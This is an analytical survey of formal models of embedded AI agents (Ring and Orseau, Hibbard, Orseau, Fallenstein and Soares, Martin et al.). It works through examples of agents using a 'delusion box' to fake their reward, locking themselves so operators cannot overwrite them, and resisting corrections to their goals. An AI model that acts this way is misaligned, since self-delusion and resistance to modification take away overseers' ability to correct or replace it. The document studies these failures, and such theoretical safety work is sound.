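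In the true environment, action 0 might have caused deletions only until the agent's last attempt. Suppose it has since become safe and would prevent a later danger that takes away half an intact step on average. If p is the probability that action 0 still causes a deletion, trying it is worthwhile only when 0.5 × (1 − p) > p, or p < 1/3. If p is higher, the agent keeps to action 1. Until the danger arrives, action 1 gives the same results whether or not action 0 is safe, so nothing the agent observes before then can change p.

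The survival agent usually has no use for the delusion box, because false observations do not help it avoid real threats. But it would use the box in a world that overwrites any agent that refuses to.

### When reward-seeking becomes survival

Statement 6 is the paper's main result about mortality. It says that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves in the same way as the optimal survival agent. The conditions are:

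- The agent knows its environment.
- The only programs that can run are the agent's original code and one simpleton.
- The simpleton always proposes itself as the next code and always sets the box to output 0, so the reward is 0 whenever it runs.
- The agent can replace its reward without losing other information. The true reward can still reach it as part of that information.

The optimal agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 while its original code runs, since accepting a lower reward would not be optimal. The reward is 0 while the simpleton runs. The survival agent scores each step of a history in the same way, and the two agents have the same horizon, so they make the same choices.

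In the lock example, locking raises the agent's expected number of intact steps from 5.86 to 9.47. Suppose that honest work gives a reward of 1 per step unlocked but only 0.5 locked, because the lock interferes with the work, and that a replaced agent gets no reward. Without a delusion box, the agent's expected total reward is 4.73 if it locks itself and 5.86 if it doesn't, so it accepts the higher risk of being replaced and keeps working unlocked. With a box that gives a reward of 1 per step, locked or unlocked, the expected total for locking rises to 9.47 while the total for staying unlocked remains 5.86, so the agent locks itself.

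Without the box, the agent locks itself only if its reward afterwards is at least 62% of what it was before, so a designer could keep it unlocked by setting the later reward below that level. With the box, this no longer works, because the agent doesn't depend on the rewards that the designer controls.

The agent can prefer locking without being sure that the box exists. If trying the box loses no reward and the agent falls back on its ordinary reward when there is no box, locking is worth 9.47P + 4.73(1 − P), where P is the agent's probability that the box exists. That exceeds 5.86 once P is above 0.24, so an agent that is only 25% sure it can fake its reward gives up half its honest reward for safety.

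### What happens to the reward after the agent is gone

Statement 6 depends on the simpleton setting the reward to 0. Ring and Orseau do not discuss a replacement program that also keeps the reward at 1, but the result follows from equation 4. The reward would be 1 on all ten steps whichever program was running, so the agent would expect a total of 10 with or without the lock. It would be indifferent to being overwritten, while the survival agent would still prefer the lock.

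| Case | Value unlocked | Value locked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, with the lock halving pay | 5.86 | 4.73 | Stays unlocked |
| Box pays 1, replacement gets 0 | 5.86 | 9.47 | Locks |
| Box pays 1, replacement gets 0.5 | 7.93 | 9.73 | Locks |
| Box pays 1, replacement gets 1 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Survival agent | 5.86 | 9.47 | Locks |

With the box, the lock is worth 3.6 × (1 − s), where s is the average reward while the replacement runs. The agent's own reward is already at the maximum, so s can't exceed it. An agent with a working box may therefore resist being overwritten or be indifferent to it, but higher rewards can't make it prefer the change, though they can in the Simpleton Gambit.

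A physical agent's response may depend on how it faked its reward. In the model, the agent has to send the box a new program at every step, so the fake reward stops when different code takes over. A physical agent might instead alter its sensor permanently, for example by soldering it so that it always reads 1. If equation 4 described how that agent valued the future, it would lose nothing when the world overwrote its code, provided that the new code left the sensor alone. It might even find it easier to make the fake reward permanent than to defend itself.

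Ring and Orseau claim that the special case applies more generally and that, "under reasonable circumstances", real reinforcement-learning agents with a delusion box could behave just like survival agents. Their argument supports this where losing the original code means losing the reward. That may be common, since an operator who finds a faked reward will probably repair the sensor as well as the program. But it is an assumption about what happens when the code is replaced, and it does not follow from the agent's utility function.

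The match is also off by one step. The survival agent's definition scores the code the world returns at the present step, but the argument for Statement 6 uses the code from the previous step, which set the present reward. In the lock example, this moves the danger from just before each reward to just after it. The lock is then worth 3.05 to the reinforcement-learning agent and 3.60 to the survival agent. Both agents still lock themselves, and the difference disappears with very long horizons.

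There is a larger difference between the informed agent and one that is still learning. Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to assume that the learning agent will behave similarly, and identically in the limit, but they do not prove it. Their Statement 5 gives reason to doubt this assumption. If a survival agent can stop exploring before it understands its world, a reinforcement-learning agent that behaves like one might do the same and never learn what the informed agent knows.

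Everitt and colleagues arrive at a similar agent by starting with one that gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied. They suggest that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy this and could be hard to stop. They say it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave the exact conditions open.

### Agents that must blind themselves

The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict that the reinforcement-learning agent avoids. To satisfy its goal with the box, it generally has to replace the observations from the inner environment, but it may need those observations to notice danger. Ring and Orseau expect one of two outcomes. The agent may first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box long enough to reach its goal. Or it may pursue the goal in the inner environment without the box, unless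 that is so dangerous that the box becomes the better choice.

It also needs to protect its code only until it reaches the goal, and even before then locking may not be worth the delay. Suppose the box can satisfy the goal in three steps and the world overwrites an unlocked agent with probability 0.1 before each step. If the agent starts immediately, it finishes with probability 0.73, for a value of 0.73/8, or 0.091. If it first spends a step locking itself, and the lock protects it from the start of that step, it finishes with probability 0.96, but on the fourth step, for a value of 0.96/16, or 0.060. It therefore doesn't lock, and wouldn't unless the danger rose to about 22% a step.

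For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau again allow only one replacement, a simpleton that lets the inner environment's observations through unchanged. The original code can keep the box producing predictable observations forever. If the simpleton takes over, the observations come from a complicated world and cause many prediction errors. The informed agent therefore behaves much like a survival agent. The learning agent has to watch the world to live longer, but watching it means making errors, which Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma".

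How strongly the agent should resist having its code replaced depends on how long its horizon is compared with the complexity of the world. If the world takes 20 bits to describe and the agent looks 10,000 steps ahead, replacing its code causes at most about 20 wrong predictions out of 10,000, so it should be nearly indifferent. If the world takes a million bits to describe, the replacement could make every prediction within the horizon wrong. Ring and Orseau suppose that a realistic environment is highly complex, as in the second case, and their comparison with the survival agent depends on this assumption.

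### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. To make the argument easier to follow, Ring and Orseau substitute a surprise-seeking agent, which gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that once the world has replaced the agent's code, it sends only a predictable 0. Surprise then requires intact code. But intact code doesn't guarantee surprise, because the agent still has to find something that it cannot predict. Equivalence with the survival agent would need both implications, and only one holds. (The paper attaches its two logical arrows to the wrong halves of this argument, though the explanation in words is sound.)

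Suppose this agent could find a surprise at every step while unlocked, but only at every second step inside a locked room. Locking would be worth 4.73 and staying unlocked 5.86, so it would stay unlocked and accept the risk, as the reinforcement-learning agent did before it had a box. It still values survival, and would lock itself if it could find just as many surprises while locked. In the paper's introduction, Ring and Orseau call the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death.

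Noise weakens this result as well. If the world sent a stream of random observations to whatever program was running, a simpleton would receive as many surprises as an intelligent agent. Under equation 4, the surprise-seeking agent would then be indifferent to being replaced. An agent that looked for information about its environment would gain nothing from the noise, so it would still have a reason to stay intact while it had experiments left to do.

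Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that keeps doing what its designers intended. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an argument about a substitute agent. The conclusion also concerns a narrow kind of success, because a designer who wants to cure a disease or run a factory does not mainly want an agent that is hard to delude. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and that the agent is still prone to harmful side effects, such as taking resources that people need.

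### Utilities defined on a model of the world

In his reply, *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard tries to prevent self-delusion without giving up ordinary goals. His agent computes its utility in two steps. First it infers the program that best explains its history of actions and observations. Then it scores the states of the world that this program describes. The program may leave the state uncertain, in which case the agent averages over the possibilities:

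u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where q is the learned program and z is a possible history of its internal states. The designer might specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its learned model that matches "John Smith" and something that matches his health. A false report that Smith is well doesn't raise its utility if its model also represents the fact that the report came from the agent's own program.

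Hibbard supports the idea with two small worlds. In one, a hidden switch is either on or off. The world sets it at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent has one sensor, which normally shows the state of the switch, but the agent can make it show anything. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the switch's current state. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it keeps observing the switch.

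The agent doesn't avoid the box at every step, though. Once it has seen the new state of the switch, it knows the next three states, so it could fake its sensor readings during those steps without losing anything. Similarly, Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model doesn't need to observe any further. His agents avoid delusion because they need information, so they are indifferent to delusion when they have all the information they need.

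*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about a broader class of designs. A reinforcement-learning agent will keep working against whatever a designer uses to stop it from seizing its reward button, including a box that punishes tampering. The problem disappears if the agent uses an evaluator to score possible futures instead of aiming for a high output from the evaluator. The paper also warns that the problem can return if the agent recognises objects only in a rough statistical way, since a convincing fake might then count as the real thing.

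Hibbard acknowledges that *Model-based Utility Functions* demonstrates the idea by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The method also requires that the designer's description match something in the learned model and that the model be accurate. On accuracy, Hibbard replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters than delusion, as when a person mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

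### What model-based utilities leave open about survival

Neither of Hibbard's worlds can change the agent's code, so his examples don't show how his agent would respond to a threat of modification. We can work out a response by using his kind of utility function in Equation 4. Suppose that John Smith is healthy on 90% of steps while the original agent looks after him and on 60% while a replacement does. In the lock example, locking then raises the expected number of healthy steps from 7.8 to 8.8. If the lock also kept the agent from reaching Smith, so that he was healthy on only 70% of steps while it was locked, the expected number would fall to 6.9 and the agent would stay unlocked. If the replacement cared for Smith equally well, the agent would be indifferent to losing its code, and if the replacement cared for him better, the agent would prefer to be replaced.

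The model-based agent thus weighs its survival against its task, whereas the deluded reinforcement-learning agent in Statement 6 no longer has a task to consider. The model-based agent can still resist modification. Hibbard explains that he refuses to become a methamphetamine addict because the drug would change his motives, and he would stop looking after the health and relationships he values now. An agent that reasons this way would object for the same reason to an operator rewriting its motives, whether the new ones were worse or only different.

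This is awkward for Hibbard's design, because he wants the agent's utility function to improve as its model does. He concedes in his later book that the agent might calculate that these updates would reduce its present utility, and act to eliminate them. For example, an agent that had matched "John Smith" to the wrong man would judge a correction by its effect on that man's health.

The agent also has to know that it can be changed. Hibbard suggests that its model of the environment should include its own physical implementation, but the models in his two examples do not. An agent whose model leaves this out would see no benefit in the lock. Hibbard acknowledges at the end of the paper that an agent may be unable to prevent other agents from corrupting its implementation.

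## Agents whose memory and computation belong to the world

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the world alter an agent's memory but not its code. At every step, the world outputs a complete record of past actions and observations, which the agent treats as its history. Normally this is the previous record with one new action and one new observation added at the end. But the world can also shorten, edit or invent the record, so an agent can be wrong about its past even when its code is intact.

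At first, the agents in the paper do not suspect that their memory and computation belong to the world. They value their actions as AIXI does, using whatever record they find. Such an agent sees no benefit in protecting its memory, whatever its utility function, just as an agent that ignores the risk to its code sees no benefit in the lock. Orseau and Ring ask whether it could ever discover its true situation.

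### Counterfeit memories

A record is true, in their definition, if it contains one action and one observation for every step so far and each earlier record is the beginning of the later ones. Any other record is counterfeit. The agent can detect some counterfeits because it knows its own policy and can check that every action in the record is the one it would have chosen. If the record shows it pressing the left button when its policy was to press the right one, something has altered the record.

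The check fails if the world tampers slightly more carefully. Suppose the world lets the agent act for ten steps, erases the last five, changes the last remaining observation, and then lets the agent continue. Every recorded action still matches the policy. If the world repeats this, then after 1,000 steps the agent has a record of about 500 steps that passes the check, although the world has tampered with it about 100 times. Each time, the world has also seen how the agent reacts to two versions of the same situation, while the agent remembers only one.

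A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, but not a false record of the right length. Whether a world can keep producing such records depends on how predictable the agent is. The prediction-seeking agent makes a limited number of errors in a world that always shows it 0, and likewise in one that always shows it 1, after which an ordinary program can reproduce its behaviour. A third world can therefore show the agent zeros up to that point and then swap its memory at every step, alternating between a history of all zeros and a history of all ones. Both records have the right length and contain the actions the agent would have taken, so the agent never notices the swaps.

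Orseau and Ring think the same trick works on the reinforcement-learning agent, because in some worlds it stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. Extra exploration may not help, because the agent still has to spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards, and the trick works as long as the world can predict when it will do so. Encrypting the record isn't a general solution either, because the agent can do that only in worlds that let it change its own memory.

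The knowledge-seeking agent is again the exception. If it has a clock, no world can alter its memory more than a finite number of times without detection. If the agent's next action were always predictable, two worlds could differ only in how they respond to the actions it never takes, and it would never tell them apart. But Orseau had already proved that this agent does eventually tell worlds apart, so its actions can't always be predictable, and a world that can't predict them can't forge a record of them. These claims about the three agents are arguments and not full proofs. The paper points out a gap in the one about the knowledge-seeking agent, which is that a world might use some mechanical rule to turn a genuine record into a convincing false one without predicting anything.

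The knowledge-seeking agent does nothing to defend its memory, which is protected as a by-product of the agent's unpredictability. For the other agents, the paper suggests that changing memories might be a particularly effective way to change an AGI's behaviour. If an agent guards its code, an operator could edit its memory instead, at least while the agent does not consider that possibility.

### Why some worlds reward only random behaviour

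The paper's third theorem applies to any agent that chooses its action from its present memory, whether or not it suspects tampering. It describes a world that works as follows:

1. On the first two steps, the world gives a reward of 0 and sets the agent's memory to a fixed state, "nothing yet".
2. The world notes the action that the agent takes on the second step.
3. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory to "nothing yet" whenever the agent repeats the noted action. Any other action earns a reward of 1, and the memory then reads "rewarded".

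A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory. It finds "nothing yet" on the second step and again on the third, repeats its action, and gets 0. This continues forever, even if its designer knew exactly how the world worked. An agent that picks uniformly from two actions avoids the noted one half the time and averages 0.5. With ten actions it averages 0.9. (The paper gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which agrees with its own construction only when there are two.)

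A pseudorandom generator would not help, because its internal state would have to be stored in the memory that the world resets. The randomness has to come from a source that the memory does not determine.

Very little randomness is enough, though. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. When its memory reads "nothing yet", it takes A with probability 0.99 and B otherwise, and when its memory reads "rewarded", it always takes B. The world almost certainly records A. After about 100 steps on average, the agent takes B, finds "rewarded" in its memory, and takes B from then on. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995. Reducing the chance of B to 0.001 raises the average to 0.9995, although the agent waits longer for its first reward. If the chance is 0, the agent is never rewarded and the average is 0.

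Orseau and Ring compare this result to mixed strategies in game theory, where a predictable player loses to an opponent who can anticipate the player's moves. In its own setting, AIXI loses nothing by being deterministic, because its history grows at every step and so it never has the same memory twice.

### Guessing the past from the present

An agent that accounts for possible tampering with its memory can reason only from what that memory contains now. It does not know what it did before, or even how many steps have passed. It can protect its memory only by acting on the world in which that memory is stored.

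Such an agent may not prefer an accurate memory. In the paper's definition, the utility function scores the memory that the world returns, whether or not that memory is accurate. A reinforcement-learning agent that reads its reward from its memory would therefore favor a false memory containing a high reward, for much the same reason that it uses the delusion box.

To choose well, the agent has to estimate which world would have produced the memory it finds. The proposed formula is

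ρ\*(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γ(t),

where the outer sum covers every world q, with prior weight w(q), and the inner sum covers every step t at which q produces the memory m. The horizon weight γ(t) says how much step t counts, and Γ is the total of these weights. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A world that produces m at steps 1 and 3 gives it probability 0.625, and a world that produces it only at step 3 gives it 0.125. If the two worlds have equal prior weight, the agent should favour the first by five to one. It should also think it is probably at step 1, because the formula favours early steps. Some such bias is unavoidable, since equal weights on infinitely many steps would not add up to a finite total.

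The formula covers only an agent that observes without acting. Adding actions creates a regress. To choose an action now, the agent has to work out what it will do next, but its next self will not remember the present and will have to work out what it did before. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over every possible sequence of past actions, as if the agent had chosen them at random.

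As a result, an agent that finds a patternless memory of 20 bits concludes, oddly, that the memory almost certainly does not record its own actions. A "copycat" world, which writes the agent's actions into its memory, would produce those bits only after one particular sequence of 20 actions out of about a million. A "static" world, which always shows those same 20 bits, has to contain them and so starts with a prior weight of roughly one in a million. These two factors are about equal, but the copycat world produces the memory only at step 20, and the halving weights above make that another million times less likely. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the effect.

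The paper concedes at the end that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. It therefore only partly answers Hibbard's objection that the space-time model relies on probabilities nobody has specified.

### A world that returns the agent's next program

If the world can also change the agent's code, the agent can't check a record by asking what it would have done, because an earlier version may have acted differently. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* covers this case. Orseau and Ring presented both papers at the 2012 AGI conference, where they won the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

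The space-time paper aims to define intelligence for an agent inside its world, building on two older definitions. Shane Legg's measure scores a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and AIXI gets the highest score. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" defines the ideal agent as the best program that a given machine can run in the time available. Orseau and Ring look for the best initial program for a world that may rewrite it at any moment.

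In the space-embedded model, as under write access, the current program π outputs an action with a proposed next program, a = ⟨a′, π′⟩, and the world returns an observation with the program that will actually run, o = ⟨o′, π⁺⟩. The paper's equation 2 gives the value of running π after history h:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | o′ₗₐₛₜ) · Σ ρ(o | ha) · [γ · u(hao) + V(π⁺, hao)]

The first sum averages over everything the current program might output, given the last observation. The second averages over everything the world might return. The bracket adds this step's utility, multiplied by its horizon weight γ, to the value of letting the returned program continue. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value before any history exists.

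AIXI's recursion takes a maximum at every step, but here the only maximum is over the initial program. Once that program is running, the equation averages over its later choices as it does over other events in the world. The equation also never uses the proposal π′ separately, so π′ matters only if it affects what the world returns.

No agent in this model does as well in the long run as every other agent in every world, because some world always singles out its program for zero reward. Changing an irrelevant line of code would not necessarily help, because the world could keep a record of the agent's initial program. There is still a best initial program, but it only has to be best on average. A world that singles out a program has to contain a description of it, so if the program is 1,000 bits long and can't be compressed, that world has a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under a simplicity prior.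 Getting zero reward there barely lowers the program's average.

### A world that also runs the program

In the space-time-embedded model, where Orseau and Ring remove the outside oracle, the separate terms for the agent's output and the world's response merge into one, since both are now things that the world computes. The final value equation is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

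summed over every possible πₜ, and the best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits for which V(π₁) is highest.

The value of a sequence of agent states is that step's weighted utility plus the value of the longer sequence, averaged over the states that the world may produce next. The formula has no separate actions and observations, because the world can read and write them directly in the agent's storage. The limit l, which applies only to the first program, is the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long.

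This arrangement lets the agent act to improve the machine it runs on. It also lets the world disable the agent in a way the earlier models excluded, by leaving its code intact but no longer executing it. The survival agent's utility depends only on whether its original code is present, so it would assign maximum utility to a future in which that code was stored on a computer that was never switched on.

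The paper describes the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other, so the agent is distinguished from the rest of the world only because the utility function reads its tape.

### The heart in the cellular automaton

The paper's main example uses a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to how many of its neighbours are on. The initial program is a square of cells. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the designers can set the cells in a 100 by 100 square, and the cells outside it may start in any state.

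The square contains the agent's "heart", the pattern whose survival the utility function rewards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest in expectation. Orseau and Ring suggest that if the square is large enough, protecting the heart for that long may require an agent that learns about its surroundings and reacts to them in sophisticated ways.

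It may also require much less. Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells, which in the Game of Life stays unchanged until something hits it. In an otherwise empty grid, a square containing only the block gets the maximum utility. If gliders always arrive along one path, the designers can put an "eater" there, a seven-cell pattern that absorbs a glider arriving at the right angle and then returns to its original shape. Using cells for learning is worthwhile only if the dangers are too varied for fixed defences.

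Once the automaton starts, the square's edge no longer reliably marks the agent's boundary, because the heart may drift away from where it began and parts of the surroundings may become part of its defences. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function could instead depend on the whole grid, for example by counting all the live cells. The agent's survival would then matter only through its effect on that count.

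### Whose utility it is

The square need not contain any pattern that represents the number its designers are maximising. Orseau and Ring make the general point that the utility and horizon functions determine which initial program is best, but that program need not contain them. They add that real choice belongs only to whatever sets the initial program, such as the programmers. Even this depends on where one starts the analysis, because the programmers are part of the world too.

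The lock example shows what this changes. Suppose a designer can install one of two programs. One locks itself and then works, and the other just works. The designer's utility is 0.8 for each step on which the original program runs and 0.3 for each step on which a replacement runs. The expected totals are

- with the lock: 9.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.3 = 7.7
- without it: 5.86 × 0.8 + 4.14 × 0.3 = 5.9

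The designer installs the program that locks itself. That program may consist of two instructions, with no utility function, model of the threat or comparison of outcomes. If the replacement earned 0.9 a step, the total would be 8.1 with the lock and 8.4 without it, so the designer would install the program without the lock.

So whether the agent wants to survive becomes two questions, whether the program behaves in ways that keep its code intact and whether whoever selected the program gains from its staying intact. An observer could settle the first by watching the program or reading it. The answers can differ. A designer who cares only about the work may select a program that strongly protects itself, and one who cares about the heart may misjudge the world and select a program that does not protect it at all. The results about reinforcement-learning and survival agents still apply, but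 they now describe which programs a selector with those utilities would choose.

A badly chosen utility function can also make a worthless program optimal. If the designer scores a reward register inside the agent's own memory, the best program may be one that just keeps writing 1 there and so gets a perfect score. This program is not deluded, because it has no goal that a false observation could satisfy.

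Nobody could carry out the selection exactly, and Orseau and Ring admit that they know little about the probabilities it requires. A designer who can't foresee the dangers would probably do better with a program that represents a goal and works out its own defences. The earlier question of what an agent's objective leads it to resist applies unchanged to such a program.

### Copies and deletions

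Orseau and Ring note that their framework lets us ask formally which part of the computation is the agent, and what it means for an agent to die. Orseau returned to these questions alone two years later. A program can die while a copy of its code still exists on another machine.

Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, models a world with many "slots", each of which can hold one agent, like a row of computers. At every step the world may copy an agent into other slots or delete it. The agents do not know which slot they occupy, and for simplicity they don't affect one another. (Interaction is a large subject of its own. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a framework for multi-agent learning that likewise drops the assumption that agents stand apart from their environment.)

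An agent's future is ordinarily whatever it will observe next, but this is ambiguous when the agent has copies. Orseau lists many possible definitions, some deliberately silly, such as counting only the observations in the slot whose number is the t-th prime. He concentrates on two views of identity. A "contentist" agent identifies with its information, so it counts the observations of all its copies, while a "locationist" agent identifies with a slot and counts only the observations made there.

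In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) offers these agents two kinds of transfer. In both, staying put earns a reward R′ at each step. In the cut-and-paste world, the agent can move to another slot and receive R. In the world of delayed deletion, the world copies the agent into a new slot, where the copy receives R. The original stays for one more step with a reward of 0, and then the world deletes it.

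| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy, then delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Contentist | Moves if R exceeds R′ | Agrees only if R exceeds R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Locationist | Stays if R′ is above 0 | Stays if R′ is above 0 |
| AIXI, after suitable experience | Takes the higher reward | Takes the higher reward |

The contentist's reluctance about the delayed deletion is surprising, since in both worlds one agent with the same information survives and collects R. The difference comes from how it weighs its copies. Orseau gives equal weight to each copy that exists at the next step, and for a moment there are two. One gets R and continues, and the other gets 0 and has no future. If the agent always agrees to the transfer, its value V therefore satisfies

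V = ½ (R + γV) + ½ × 0, which gives V = R/(2 − γ),

where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Always staying is worth R′/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the agent agrees only if R is more than 11 times R′, and with γ = 0.99 only if it is more than 101 times R′. In effect, the agent treats each transfer as an even chance of death, and a patient agent has more to lose.

Orseau calls the equal weighting arbitrary. Some weighting is necessary, because otherwise the number of copies could grow faster than the discounting shrinks their value, and the total would be infinite. But the doomed copy need not count as much as the surviving one. With the same reward, world and code, if the agent gave weight 0.9 to the surviving copy and 0.1 to the doomed one, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would fall from 11 to about 2.1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it would be 1.1, and the agent would treat the two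 kinds of transfer almost alike.

The locationist refuses both transfers because each one leaves its slot with nothing. It would turn down a reward of 1 elsewhere to keep 0.01 where it is. One version of this agent always cares about the same slot. Another cares about whichever slot it currently occupies, which puts it in conflict with its successors. Suppose the world copies it from slot 1 into slots 1 and 2, and both copies receive the same observation. Neither can tell where it is, so each gives half its concern to each slot. The original agent cares only about slot 1, but it has to plan for a successor there that will also try to benefit slot 2, even though their code is identical.

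AIXI has no definition of its future copies and predicts its next observation from its record. The agents that survive to make later choices have records of successful transfers. An agent that has accepted five transfers in a row remembers five rewards of R. Each original left behind received a reward of 0, but the world deleted it one step later. Orseau calls this a kind of "anthropic effect" and concludes that AIXI never expects the world to delete it. He expects the learning versions of the contentist and the locationist to behave like AIXI if they consider every computable world, because they cannot learn about the other copies from what they observe. They can act on their views of identity only if their designers tell them that copying happens.

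These problems arise because the agent's utility depends on which observations count as its own. A utility that depends only on the result of a task avoids them. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that make identical copies of themselves to do a single agent's task better or more efficiently. If their utility depends only on the task's result, losing a copy matters only as far as it affects that result.

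### Trusting a successor

The space-time model treats the agent's later versions as ordinary parts of the world. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) agree that this model suits real machines better than AIXI's framework, but object that it creates a problem of trust. AIXI assumes its later choices will be good, whereas an embedded agent has to work this out by reasoning about a program as capable as itself, and mathematical logic limits what it can conclude.

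Their agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, that successor will depart from its own default only when it has a proof. The agent would therefore try to argue that whatever the successor proves is true, so the successor's choices are safe.

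If the agent and its successor use the same system of proof, the agent can't make this argument. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones, so an agent with a sound system can't approve even an obviously safe successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares call this the "Löbian obstacle". It also applies to leaving the code unchanged, since in their model an unchanged agent is an identical successor.

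Simply assuming that successors are trustworthy leads to a different failure. Suppose the agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is called the "procrastination paradox". An agent that doesn't assume its successors are trustworthy can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

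The paper offers two partial solutions:

- The agent starts with a strong system of proof, and each successor uses a slightly weaker one that the previous system can show to be sound. An agent with seven levels to spare can approve seven rewrites, and after that it can approve no more.
- Each system trusts the next for a limited class of statements, those that a check of some finite number of steps would expose if they were false. "The agent never destroys the world" belongs to this class. This allows an endless series of rewrites. The statement that the button will get pressed eventually does not belong to it, since no finite wait can show that it is false.

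Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty, and it also can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. This matters because the machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. If the proof system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a "proof" of anything, including, by luck, one in favour of the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

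Orseau and Ring seem not to have answered the objection in print, although their 2012 paper contains something close to a reply. They acknowledge that an embedded agent has to reason about itself if it calculates the consequences of its actions. But they say their framework avoids the issue, because it scores each program by what happens when the world runs it and picks the one with the highest score. That program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best.

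This is a good answer for a selector outside the world with unlimited computing power. It does not help an agent that must choose its own successor, because that agent is itself the selector and can only reason about programs as its own code allows. The objection is also limited, since it concerns agents that insist on proof. Fallenstein and Soares reply that the button argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and that almost the same paradox arises in one system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

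The problem of trust also applies to programs that an agent starts within itself. *Embedded Agency* warns that an agent may create other optimisers as subroutines, sometimes by accident, which become dangerous if they grow powerful and pursue different goals.

It may also affect whether an agent defends its code. In the lock example, locking is worthwhile if the original code will earn more than its replacement. An agent that acts only on proof would have to prove this about its own later choices, and it may be unable to if those choices depend on proofs it hasn't found yet. It might then leave its code unlocked, even though its utility function favours locking it.

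## Death as the end of percepts, and the sign of the reward

When the world overwrites an agent's code in Orseau and Ring's models, another program takes over and the history continues. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the end of the history, after which the agent sees and does nothing, as when a machine burns in a fire and nothing replaces it. They can model this without adding anything to AIXI, because its prior already leaves some probability unassigned at each step. They propose to interpret that missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

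### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1

A percept is whatever the environment returns at one step, here an observation together with a reward. Under an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of all possible next percepts sum to 1. Under a semimeasure they may sum to less, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a,

L(ha) = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha), summed over every possible percept e.

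Suppose three programs are consistent with everything the agent has seen. Program A has 50% of the remaining weight and will show a red light next, with a reward of 1. Program B has 30% and will show a green light, with a reward of 0.4. Program C has 20% and will run forever without producing any more output. The agent gives red a probability of 0.5 and green a probability of 0.3, so the loss is 0.2.

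Leaving program C out of the prior would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. No algorithm can work that out for every program, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. A program that has been silent for a million steps may be about to print something. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that theorists can list all the programs but cannot filter out the ones that stop, so they have to keep them all.

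In exchange, they get a prior that a computer can approximate from below, by running more and more programs and raising its estimate of a percept's probability each time another program produces that percept. Removing the programs that stop would destroy this property. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no program's successive guesses could converge on the resulting prior. Solomonoff normalisation, a milder fix, keeps every program but divides the probabilities at each step by their sum. In the example, red rises to 0.625 and green to 0.375. A program can approximate these numbers too, though its estimates may have to move down as well as up.

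### Reading the loss as a chance of death

Martin and colleagues define an agent as dying at step t if the environment produces no percept at that step. The semimeasure loss is the probability that this happens. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent never acts again.

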